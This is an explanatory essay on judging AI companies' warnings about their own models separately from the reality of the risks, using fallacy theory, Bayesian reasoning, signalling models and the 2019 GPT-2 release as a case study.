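# Separating the credibility of an AI company's claims from the reality of the risks it describes

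## Four questions that debates about AI warnings run together

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often warn the public about their own products, citing mass-produced fake text, lost jobs, cyberattacks, biological weapons and human extinction. Critics reply that such warnings help the companies sell models, raise money or obtain favourable laws. The debate that follows usually confuses how far to trust a company with whether the danger it describes exists.

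Most of these warnings come from a few firms that build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. All three sell access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also relied on investors to pay for the computing power needed to train them. Each company tests its models before release and publishes some of the results. Outsiders can put questions to a released model, but they can rarely examine an unreleased one or the company's internal records without the company's permission, so the firm that knows most about a danger is often the one with the most money at stake. A few outside bodies, including the UK government's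 AI Security Institute and the American non-profit METR, run their own tests, often with access that the company has granted.

A hypothetical AI company, Arden, announces that its newest model can take over a weakly defended corporate network without human help. It will therefore sell the model only to approved customers, and it asks the government to require a license for anyone who builds an equally capable model.

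A reporter who asks "Is this just hype?" might be asking whether Arden believes its own warning (its sincerity), whether it gains when other people believe it (its interest), whether its earlier claims of the same kind came true (its track record), or whether the model can take over the network. Arden's spokesman could answer one of these questions honestly without telling her what she wanted to know. Only the last question is about the model, and its answer doesn't depend on anybody's character. Arden has stated a specific threat, a danger precise enough to check, so someone can test the claim by setting up a weakly defended network and letting the model loose on it.

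Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible sets of answers, and none of them is contradictory. A firm that makes measles vaccine gains from warning that measles can kill, and the warning is true. The biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He defended his book for decades afterwards, which is hard to explain unless he meant it, but famine on that scale did not come. The shepherd boy in Aesop's fable had repeatedly lied about wolves, but his last warning was true. A roofer who tells every household on a street that its roof is failing, without inspecting any of them, is a fraud, but some of the roofs may still be failing.

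Arden could fit any of these patterns. Its engineers might sincerely believe the warning because the model got through a test network whose defences someone had forgotten to switch on. Or its marketing department might have written the announcement without reading any test results, and the model might still be able to do everything the announcement describes.

The answer to one question can be evidence about the others, even though it does not settle them. People with good records and nothing to gain are right more often than people with bad records and a product to sell. Likelihood ratios measure how much this difference should change the probability that a warning is true. A costly signal (a sacrifice too large for someone who did not believe the warning) is better evidence of sincerity than a press release.

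Critics who say a company gains from its warnings usually cite one of three motives. A model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, so the warning also advertises the model to customers and investors. Talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as fraud or biased decisions. And alarm can lead governments to write rules that large firms can afford to follow but small rivals cannot. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they should restrain.

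Companies can also gain from reassuring people, since few customers want a product that frightens them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a possible example in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, on the page *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By their account, he left that threat out when he testified before Congress in 2023, and listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects. This is weak evidence of concealment, because Altman signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI two weeks after the hearing. But an observer who assumes that companies always have a financial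 reason to raise alarm will look only for exaggeration, and will miss a danger that a company had reason to play down.

### Judging a claim by where it came from

Logicians call it the genetic fallacy to judge a claim true or false by its origin alone. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) connects this fallacy with a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach popularized in 1938. The "context of discovery" is how someone came to hold a belief, which is a matter for psychology, sociology and history. The "context of justification" is the evidence for the belief. People commit the fallacy when they treat facts about how a belief arose as if they were evidence for or against it.

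The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. A clunking noise causes a driver to think that the car needs a service, and is also a good reason to think so. Ward discusses a harder example from Sigmund Freud, who traced the belief that good is rewarded after death to a childish need for protection, and concluded that nobody is justified in holding it. If Freud's psychology is right, people would hold the belief whether or not it was true. Its popularity would then no longer be a reason to believe it, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to disbelieve it. Similarly, in Arden's case, if the company would have issued its warning whatever the model could do, the warning carries no information, and corporate networks are as safe or unsafe as they were before.

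The circumstantial ad hominem, a close relative of the genetic fallacy, means rejecting a claim because of the speaker's situation or interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists who produce studies showing that pollution from their factories is within the law. People may reject the studies as self-serving, but the studies may be sound.

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and novelist, thought this habit so common by 1941 that he gave it a name, "Bulverism". In his invented story, five-year-old Ezekiel Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain what led him to the mistake.

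Lewis objected mainly to the order of these steps. If a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance, a friend who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sum before studying the man's psychology. If the sum is wrong, the wish may explain the mistake. Lewis later wrote in the essay that "Bulverism tries to show that the other man has causes and not reasons", while we ourselves have reasons and not causes (quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017). Everybody's beliefs have causes, so anyone can use this argument against an opponent. Arden's critics can say that it warns because it wants customers, and Arden can say that the critics scoff because they want attention or have built careers on predicting that AI would disappoint, but neither remark is about the network.

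Some philosophers think textbooks are too hard on arguments that point to a speaker's bias. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, David Hitchcock accepts that bias cannot prove a claim false, but he denies that real people argue as if it could. He thinks that when they point to someone's financial interest, they mean that the audience should be on its guard, and that is good advice. John Woods similarly argues in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem* that raising a doubt about an opponent's good faith is not a logical mistake, provided the doubt is presumptive and provisional.

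One of Hitchcock's own examples suggests that the distinction is harder to maintain than this. In 2005 Howard Barker, a Canadian climate scientist, showed an audience a slide stating that people with much to lose from a change of policy backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Asked what conclusion he wanted the audience to draw, Barker answered that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth. He agreed that his point had been to warn people to scrutinise the argument carefully only after Hitchcock suggested to him by email that such remarks typically serve that purpose. That may have been his point, but an audience told that the critics don't care about the truth may well not scrutinise anything. Checking a warning because Arden profits from it is sound, but dismissing it for that reason is a fallacy, and the usual remark that Arden would say that leaves the listener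 to choose between the two.

### When the speaker matters

Philosophers call it testimony when one person tells another that something is so, and everyone depends on it. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than relying on what other people report.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main competing positions on what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on other testimony. Otherwise, they argue, it would be reasonable to believe a random blogger. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe people by default, as a traveller does when asking a stranger the way to the hotel. Both require that the hearer have no unanswered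 reason to think the particular testimony is false or unlikely to be true. A speaker's strong interest in being believed can be such a reason. So on either theory, Arden's critics may bring up its financial interest when it asks the public to take its word.

The same literature bears on track record and sincerity. One objection to treating all testimony alike is that people are reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others. A friend who is always right about her taste in music may be a poor guide to politics. A company's record on one kind of forecast is therefore weak evidence about its forecasts of another kind. As for sincerity, an executive can mean what he says and still be mistaken. Sincerity may also be hard to judge. Several philosophers cite evidence from social psychology that people are not very good at telling when testimony is false, though other researchers dispute this.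 If that evidence is right, a viewer who decides from an interview that an executive is sincere has learned little.

All of this applies when the hearer has to take somebody's word. It hardly applies to an argument she can follow or a test she can repeat. For example, she can check each step of a geometry proof even if a liar wrote it.

The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton treated a witness's word as fallible but reasonable evidence for accepting or rejecting a claim. With Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, he also listed questions for evaluating any appeal to expert opinion, including whether the expert works in the right field, what exactly the expert asserted, whether other experts agree, whether the expert is personally reliable, and whether evidence supports the assertion. Arden's interest in sales bears on its reliability, but matters much less once the evidence can be examined.

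How much a reader has to trust Arden depends on the evidence the company has published. A press release offers only the company's word. A technical report with records of the model's actions is partly an argument, since a security engineer can read the records and judge whether the steps would work. She still has to trust that the records are genuine and that Arden did not pick its one success out of a hundred attempts. If an independent laboratory then runs the model against its own network, that is an outside check, and the result depends little on Arden's honesty. Arden's motives are still worth considering, because they can help the engineer decide where to look. A company can practise selective disclosure, publishing true findings for their effect while withholding others, and checking the published findings will not reveal the missing ones.

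Most people cannot read the engineer's records either. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for policy makers, recommends "social expertise" for people in this position, meaning the everyday skill of deciding whom to believe when one cannot judge what to believe. It suggests asking whether the arguments make sense, which experts seem more credible, which side has more support, what interests or biases are present, and how reliable the experts have been before. Only the first question concerns the claim itself. Even an outside check of an AI company's claim reaches a member of the public as somebody's report. But it lets her rely on the word of the laboratory, which may have nothing to sell, and ask about its interests and track record instead of Arden's.

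### Two opposite errors

An observer can go wrong by dismissing a threat because the person warning about it profits. Yudkowsky and Soares complain about people who conclude from the dishonesty of company chiefs that AI could not be a severe threat. They point out that researchers with no corporate incentive, themselves included, were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before these companies existed, and they say they advised Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI. This history is good evidence that the companies did not invent the worry as an advertisement, but not that the worry is correct, and the two men have a book and a cause of their own to promote. They also write that whether talk of danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger is real. That is true, but someone whose only evidence is a chief executive's word still has to discount that word, and may reasonably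 remain unconvinced until better evidence arrives.

It is equally a mistake to accept that a threat is real because an expert warns of it. This is traditionally called the ad verecundiam fallacy. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fallacies, people commit it when they defer to someone who is not an authority on the subject, or when authorities disagree and they rely on only some of them. Both mistakes are easy to make with AI. The head of an AI company may know as much as anyone about training models without being an authority on how employers will behave or how hard it is to grow a dangerous virus in a laboratory. People with no stake in the matter are not necessarily experts either. *If Anyone Builds It* includes Lina Khan among the people outside the industry who have voiced concern. In 2023, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she put the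 chance that AI kills everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent". She was not selling an AI model, but she had no special way to estimate that probability.

Expert reassurance calls for the same care. Suppose Arden's chief scientist says the model could never break into anything. She has real knowledge and an interest in being believed, but her claim can still be tested by trying the model on the weakly defended network.

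## How much a warning from an interested party should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10%, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

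odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the threat is real, divided by its probability if the threat is not real. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use it to measure how informative a piece of evidence is. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the threat, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

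Suppose a security engineer knows how earlier models performed, and before Arden's announcement she puts the probability that its new model can take over a weakly defended network at 10%. Imagine first that the warning comes from a university laboratory with nothing to sell. The laboratory would have a 90% chance of issuing it if the model had the ability and a 10% chance if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 9, so her odds should rise from 1:9 to 1:1, which is a probability of 50%.

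Arden gains if people believe the warning, so it is more willing to issue a false one. Suppose it would warn with probability 0.9 if the threat were real and 0.6 if it were not. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so the warning raises the engineer's probability that the threat is real from 10% to only about 14%.

Arden and the laboratory are equally likely to warn of a real threat, so the whole difference between 14% and 50% comes from false alarms. The engineer cannot look up the 0.6, but she can estimate it by asking what Arden would have announced if its tests had gone badly, and how often it has raised alarms about models that turned out to be harmless.

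### When a motive turns a warning into evidence of safety

The stronger Arden's motive to exaggerate, the closer the ratio comes to 1. If Arden would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not the threat is real, the ratio is 1 and the engineer's belief stays at 10%. Some critics treat a company's alarm as a sign that there is nothing to fear. They are right only if the ratio is below 1, meaning that Arden warns more often when the threat is absent than when it is real.

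A company could be more likely to warn of a threat when it is not real. One with a truly dangerous model might keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, while one with a disappointing model might advertise it as dangerous to get attention. If Arden warned with probability 0.3 when the threat was real and 0.6 when it was not, its warning would lower the engineer's probability to about 5%. But a critic who believes Arden behaves this way has to show evidence of the pattern, such as dangerous models that it hid and harmless ones that it advertised as dangerous. Evidence that Arden profits from alarm does not establish the pattern.

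*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares philosophers' formal models of both kinds of bad source. In a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, an unreliable source's reports are no more informative than coin flips, so they have a ratio of 1. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere also allow for "anti-reliable" sources, such as a used-car dealer whose praise for one car makes the customer prefer the other.

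The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. If Arden would call its model harmless with probability 0.9 when it is harmless and 0.6 when it is not, the reassurance should lower the engineer's estimate from 10% to about 7%. If the university laboratory would say the same with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its reassurance should lower the estimate to about 1%.

### What an outside test adds

Suppose an independent laboratory now runs Arden's model against its own network, and the model takes over the network. If this result is ten times as probable when the threat is real (0.9) as when it is not (0.09), the engineer multiplies her odds by 10. The table also shows the effect of a much better test, with a ratio of 100.

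| Who warned | After the warning | After a test with ratio 10 | After a test with ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or a source that always warns | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| Arden (ratio 1.5) | 14% | 63% | 94% |
| A disinterested laboratory (ratio 9) | 50% | 91% | 99% |

After the first test, someone who gives Arden's word a little weight puts the probability of the threat at 63%, and someone who gives it none puts it at 53%. Both now think the threat more likely than not, and nearly all of the increase came from the test. Before any test, a warning from Arden and one from the disinterested laboratory lead to estimates 36 percentage points apart. The weaker test narrows that gap to 28 points and the stronger one to 5. A failed test would also resolve most of the disagreement. With the same figures, it would lower the engineer's estimate to about 2% if she had given Arden's warning some weight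 and about 1% if she had not.

All of this assumes that Arden did not choose what the testers saw. Suppose a model without the claimed ability still has a 9% chance of breaking into any one network by luck, perhaps because someone left a password in a file. Arden privately tries ten networks and invites the testers to repeat the attack on one where it succeeded. If the ten results are independent, the weaker model has a 61% chance of breaking into at least one network. The likelihood ratio of the demonstration then falls from 10 to about 1.6, which makes it hardly better evidence than Arden's unsupported claim.

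The engineer should also be careful when a test result reaches her only through the company. Hahn and colleagues show that a partly reliable source can raise a belief only so far, however strong the evidence it reports. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that Arden reports its tests accurately and a 40% chance that its reports are as random as a coin flip. Then even a reported result that would be conclusive if genuine has a likelihood ratio of only 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2), and should raise her belief to no more than about 31%. More impressive results should not move her past that figure unless they also give her a reason to trust Arden's reports more.

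Multiplying 1.5 by 10 also assumes that the warning and the test are separate pieces of evidence. If Arden warned only because it had run a similar test itself, the engineer learns less from the warning once she has seen the outside result, and her answer should lie between 53% and 63%. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, discusses the extreme case. His character Arthur hears equally surprising claims from a famous geologist, talking about rocks, and a delinquent fourteen-year-old. He gives the geologist's claim a probability of 90% and the teenager's 10%, which is sensible while he has only their word. Two other speakers explain their claims about physics, one with detailed arguments and references and the other with leaps of faith, so Arthur can judge the explanations themselves. An expert's opinion is evidence mainly because good arguments tend to persuade experts, and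 Yudkowsky thinks the expert's standing adds very little once Arthur has the argument. But a listener who knows only the expert's standing can still learn a lot from the argument.

This holds only if the listener has the whole argument, and she seldom does. Arden's staff may have seen failures that never reached the published report, so their honesty still matters. The listener also has to be able to tell a good argument from a bad one. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends intelligent people who decline to act on arguments they cannot refute, such as the argument that we live in a computer simulation. If a reader would find a false argument about network security just as convincing as a true one, then her being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the argument is true, so she does better to judge the speaker instead.

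### The boy who cried wolf

Critics of AI companies often cite Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, a newsletter piece about whether that model is dangerous or over-hyped, Mathew Ingram imagines that the boy is also selling shares in Wolf Inc. to venture capitalists. He adds that people who use the fable nearly always leave out the end, when the wolf turns up.

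Suppose the villagers do not know which of two kinds of boy they have hired. A discriminating boy warns with probability 0.9 when there is a wolf and 0.1 when there is none. An always-alarmed boy warns with probability 0.9 in both cases. The villagers think the two kinds are equally likely, so the probability of a warning when there is no wolf is the average of 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.5. The first warning is therefore 1.8 times as likely when there is a wolf (0.9) as when there is none (0.5). If wolves come on 10% of nights, that warning raises the probability of a wolf to about 17%.

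The villagers run up the hill and find no wolf. An always-alarmed boy was nine times as likely as a discriminating one to raise a false alarm, so the probability that their boy is discriminating drops from 50% to 10%. The chance that he would shout when there is no wolf is now 0.82, which makes his next shout about 1.1 times as likely if there is a wolf as if there isn't. That shout raises the probability of a wolf from 10% to 11%.

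One proven false alarm is enough to make the boy's second warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make a wolf less likely. The villagers face almost the same danger as on a night when nobody shouts, so they should keep the same guard they would keep then. The false alarm should count against the boy only if they went and checked.

A boy who always cries wolf without looking at the field is not exactly a liar. In *Bayesian Bullshit*, Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) model such speakers, who neither know nor care about the truth, as senders without information. They find that uncertainty about whether a speaker knows anything can sometimes leave the listener better off, although some people think such speakers do more harm than liars.

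The boy can win back the villagers' trust if they check the field on a night when he has said nothing and find no wolf. In this example, that returns the probability that he is discriminating from 10% to 50%. Being right about a wolf doesn't help him, because both kinds of boy shout when there is one. Similarly, an AI company with a record of false alarms could recover some credibility by releasing a model without a warning, provided that outsiders then confirmed that the model was harmless.

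A warning can damage the boy's reputation before anyone checks it. Villagers who think a wolf comes on 10% of nights should lower the probability that he is discriminating from 50% to 17% when he shouts, because an always-alarmed boy is more likely to shout. Those who think a wolf comes on 80% of nights should lower it only to 45%. Two observers who disagree about the dangers of AI can therefore read the same announcement, reason correctly, and disagree more than before about the company's credibility.

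Collins and colleagues found that people adjust their trust this way. They asked 131 people to rate a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10, before and after hearing the speaker make a claim. An expected claim (that drinking plenty is good for a cough) raised the rating by 0.45 on average, and an unexpected one (that Valium is good for a cough) lowered it by 1.12. In a repeat with 79 online workers, the rise was similar, but the fall was too small to distinguish from no change.

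### Talk, sacrifice and silence

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from such messages when the sender knows more and wants something different. In the model, the sender can credibly report only a range that contains the truth, and the reports get less precise as the two sides' preferences move apart.

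Suppose the danger of a model lies somewhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The government wants precautions that match the danger, and Arden, an AI company, wants them 10 points stricter because strict rules hurt its rivals. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. If the government took exact figures at face value, Arden would say "50" when the danger was 40, to get the response it prefers. The government knows this, so Arden cannot credibly give an exact figure. It can credibly communicate only whether the danger is above or below 30. The government answers "below" with precautions of 15 and "above" with 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the danger is exactly 30, Arden wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30 it prefers 15, and above 30 it prefers 65, so it has no reason to misreport.

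If Arden wanted precautions 25 points stricter or more, nothing it said would carry any information. The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2024) describe two extremes, one where both sides want the same thing and the speaker can reveal everything, and one where each side's gain is always the other's loss and the listener can do no better than ignore the speaker. The interests of AI companies and the public usually fall between these extremes, because a company does not want its own model to cause a catastrophe either.

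A company can make its warning more credible by giving something up. Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market is the standard account of such costly signals. In the model, able people find education easier than others do, so a degree can show an employer that an applicant is able even if it taught nothing useful. The signal works because it is harder to send for those who lack the quality it is supposed to show.

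Suppose Arden could earn $200 million by selling its model to everyone. If it believes the model is dangerous, it also expects $500 million in lawsuits, so holding the model back saves it money. If it believes the model is harmless, holding it back costs $200 million. Only a company that believes its own warning will then restrict sales. But if a reputation for having a model too dangerous to sell would attract investment worth $250 million to the company, it would restrict sales even if it did not believe the warning, so the restriction would not show whether it did. The same reasoning applies to an employee who resigns in protest, or to a company that delays selling its shares. Even when a sacrifice shows that people believe their warning, it is evidence of danger only to the extent that they are likely to be right.

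American federal courts normally exclude hearsay, but they can admit a statement by an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Such admissions are valuable partly because they are rare. Suppose the AI company Arden would admit to a failure of its safeguards with probability 0.2 if the failure had happened and 0.01 if it had not. The admission is 20 times as likely if the failure happened, so an engineer who had put the probability of a failure at 10% should raise it to 69%. With AI warnings, it can be hard to tell which statements are against the company's interest. An admission that customers' data leaked plainly is, but a claim that the model is frighteningly good at breaking into networks may not be, since it could also advertise the model's abilities.

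Withheld information can be evidence too. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom found that buyers in his model expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year. For example, sellers might each hold a certificate scoring their product from 1 to 10, which they can hide but cannot forge. If buyers assumed that an unscored product was average, worth 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would publish. The average of those who stayed silent would then fall to 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would publish as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller with a 1 has any reason to stay silent.

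The meaning of Arden's silence depends on what Arden wants people to believe. If it wants its model to seem powerful and announces a break-in without publishing the records, the records are probably less impressive than the announcement. If it says the model is safe but publishes no test results, the tests may have gone badly.

Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that the seller has something to hide. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example where the seller's test is sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result can stay silent and look the same as one with no result. If half of all products are bad and half of all tests are inconclusive, a silent seller's product is bad with probability two-thirds. Under full unravelling, it would certainly be bad. Requiring companies to register their tests before running them would remove this way of hiding bad results.

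Weak evidence for a claim can count against it for a related reason. Hahn and colleagues mention a reference letter that praises a student for being punctual and polite. If the writer knows the student well, the reader infers that there was nothing better to report. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) explains the general pattern by the listener's expectation that someone trying to persuade will use the strongest evidence available. If that evidence is weak, the case is probably weak too. If Arden's only evidence for its warning is a thirty-second video, an engineer who sees it can reasonably become more doubtful than she was before.

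### How people weigh a speaker's motives

Several experiments suggest that people combine source and evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem*, studied arguments that condemn an idea because Hitler supported it. In two experiments, they asked participants for their own probabilities and used these to calculate how convincing they should find such an argument. In a third, the researchers supplied the frequencies themselves. Participants' ratings were close to the calculated values.

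Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues. In one, a speaker tells a listener that a drug is safe because he has read that either one experiment or fifty found no side effects. He read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Ratings were higher with more experiments and with the better source, and the two together raised ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects, as multiplication would in the middle of the scale.

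In their second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated their belief that an energy drink would give them more energy, before and after reading an argument for it. The argument came from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email, and it cited laboratory tests, quoted athletes, or praised the drink's bubbles and name. The source made a significant difference only when the argument quoted athletes. This fits the idea that motive matters less when evidence is strong. But the spammer could have made up the laboratory figures in the email, so a careful reader would have discounted them heavily. Each version also had only 20 readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the source.

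People may also count a distrusted speaker's word against a claim more readily than the evidence justifies. In another experiment by Collins and colleagues, 99 people rated a claim from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning who had made it. A reliable source, such as a clinical nurse specialist giving medical advice, raised the rating by 1.84 on average, while an unreliable one, such as a drug addict, lowered it by 0.72. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 online workers, the rise was 2.23 and the fall was 1.73. These participants took the unreliable speaker's word as evidence for the opposite, although nobody had told them that he was wrong more often than chance.

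Financial interests also have a large effect on whether people believe a claim. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, showed 439 students and 199 other American adults scientific claims followed by criticisms. In one example, a scientist says that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some participants learned that his study had no control group, and others that the manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for eight years. On a 6-point scale of agreement, flaws in the research lowered support by 0.63 points among the students and 0.57 among the other adults. Conflicts of interest lowered it by 0.59 and 0.83 points, respectively. The differences between the two kinds of criticism were too small to show that either did more damage.

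A missing control group removes most of a study's support for a claim, whereas a consultancy is only a reason to check the study. But these participants had no way to check anything, and Barnes and colleagues did not measure what they would have believed if no scientist had made the claim, so the results can't show that anyone discounted too much. The participants do seem to have been wrong to care so little about competence. Learning that a scientist's colleagues thought him sloppy, or that he had trained at a university with low standards, made no significant difference in either group. Yet a careless tester raises false alarms just as a greedy one does, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. An audience that argues about whether Arden is honest may forget to ask whether its tests are any good.

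Readers can also overlook the interests of critics. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 short news articles for *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*. In each, a scientist made a claim and someone else called it debatable. In half of them, the person who disagreed had a stake in the matter, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. A group of 105 psychology students took this into account when judging the claim. Two other groups, of 110 people recruited online and 105 from the general Australian public, mostly did not. The articles included only a few words about the critic's employer, but news reports about AI seldom include more.

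### Acting on a warning that may be false

People often have to act before they know whether a warning is true. The usual rule is to take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the threat times the loss the threat would cause. This assumes that the precaution works and that the people paying for it can afford it.

Suppose a hospital has an old, weakly defended network. If Arden's warning is true, criminals will use a model like Arden's to break in, which will cost the hospital $10 million. A new network that would keep them out costs $1.2 million. Before the warning, the probability of this break-in was 10%, so the expected loss was $1 million and the new network was not worth buying. The warning, though doubtful and from an interested company, raises the probability to about 14% and the expected loss to about $1.43 million, so the new network is now worth buying.

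However, Arden's warning changes the decision only within a narrow range of prices, from $1 million to $1.43 million. If the new network had cost less, the hospital should have bought it even without the warning, and if it had cost more, the warning would not have been enough to justify buying it. This supports Ingram's conclusion that it is a good idea to protect the sheep even if the boy may be wrong about the wolf. When a precaution costs little compared with the loss, it is often worth taking at the probability people had before anyone warned them, and the argument about the company's motives makes no difference.

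The obvious objection is that the rule rewards alarmists. Someone who cannot show that a threat is likely can always describe a larger loss, and if the loss is human extinction, even a very small probability seems to justify almost any expense. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying to avoid. The rule also affects what companies do. If every warning leads to a licensing law that keeps out Arden's rivals, Arden will warn more often when there is no threat, and its warnings will become less informative.

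When checking a warning is cheap, it is best to check before acting on it. Suppose the hospital can pay $20,000 for an independent laboratory to try Arden's model on a copy of the hospital's network. As assumed earlier, the model has a 0.9 chance of getting in if the threat is real and a 0.09 chance if it is not. If the model gets in, the probability of the threat is 63% and the hospital buys the new network. If it fails, the probability is about 2% and the hospital keeps the old one. The expected cost of this plan, including the risk that the test misses a real threat, is about $410,000, compared with $1.2 million for buying the new network at once and $1.43 million for doing nothing.

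Checking also means that false alarms hurt the company that raises them, because a failed test exposes them, just as the villagers' search did when they found no wolf. And the hospital can choose precautions that don't pay whoever raised the alarm. Arden gains nothing from a new network bought from another company, but it may gain a great deal from a license that its rivals can't get.

Some threats have no easy test. Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether AI will cause human extinction, so whether to act on that warning depends almost entirely on the starting probability and the size of the loss, and people who distrust the company should get their estimates of both from other sources. Waiting for a test can also be dangerous. If the laboratory needs a month and the attacks could begin next week, the hospital can take its oldest machines off the network now and reconnect them if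 the model fails the test.

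## GPT-2 in 2019: wrong about the model, right about later ones

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues any passage of text it is given. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI was then a research laboratory with no products to sell, and researchers expected it to publish the model. But it released only a smaller version with 124 million parameters, explaining in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was worried about malicious use.

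OpenAI named four possible misuses of GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. It also acknowledged that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water and that, even on familiar topics, it produced reasonable text only about half the time. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, and said that it was not sure the decision was right and that other researchers could build the same thing. Headline writers were less careful, and *Wired* called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public".

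OpenAI then released the model in stages, with a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full model in November.

### The critics of 2019

Many researchers thought OpenAI wanted publicity. OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model, but Matt Gardner, a researcher, said in a tweet reprinted by The Next Web that he knew of no researcher who had seen it. He concluded that OpenAI had hyped the story on purpose. According to an article on Zeus News, Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using danger as clickbait.

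The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. Without access to the model, outsiders could not tell how dangerous it was. EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. Security researchers keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, but no manufacturer can fix the public's willingness to believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model. EFF feared that other labs would copy the secrecy.

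Others doubted that GPT-2 was unusually dangerous. In Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, Anandkumar said, "We're still very far away from the risks". In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang noticed that the English-speaking unicorns in OpenAI's showpiece story had one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. He thought none of the published samples was good enough for a criminal to use. He also suspected OpenAI of showing only its best results, but he had looked at the wrong page of raw samples, and he later added a correction saying that the raw samples were much closer to the chosen ones. Zhang agreed that OpenAI was right to raise the question of misuse and objected only to withholding the model because of it.

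Some of the surprise at GPT-2's abilities was genuine. The model's unicorn story shocked Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI intern. He recalled in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that in late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue system for a single plausible sentence.

OpenAI did stand to gain from attention. Its announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, and in July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it. OpenAI was not selling the model, so it lost little by withholding it except goodwill among researchers. The decision was therefore weak evidence that OpenAI believed its own warnings.

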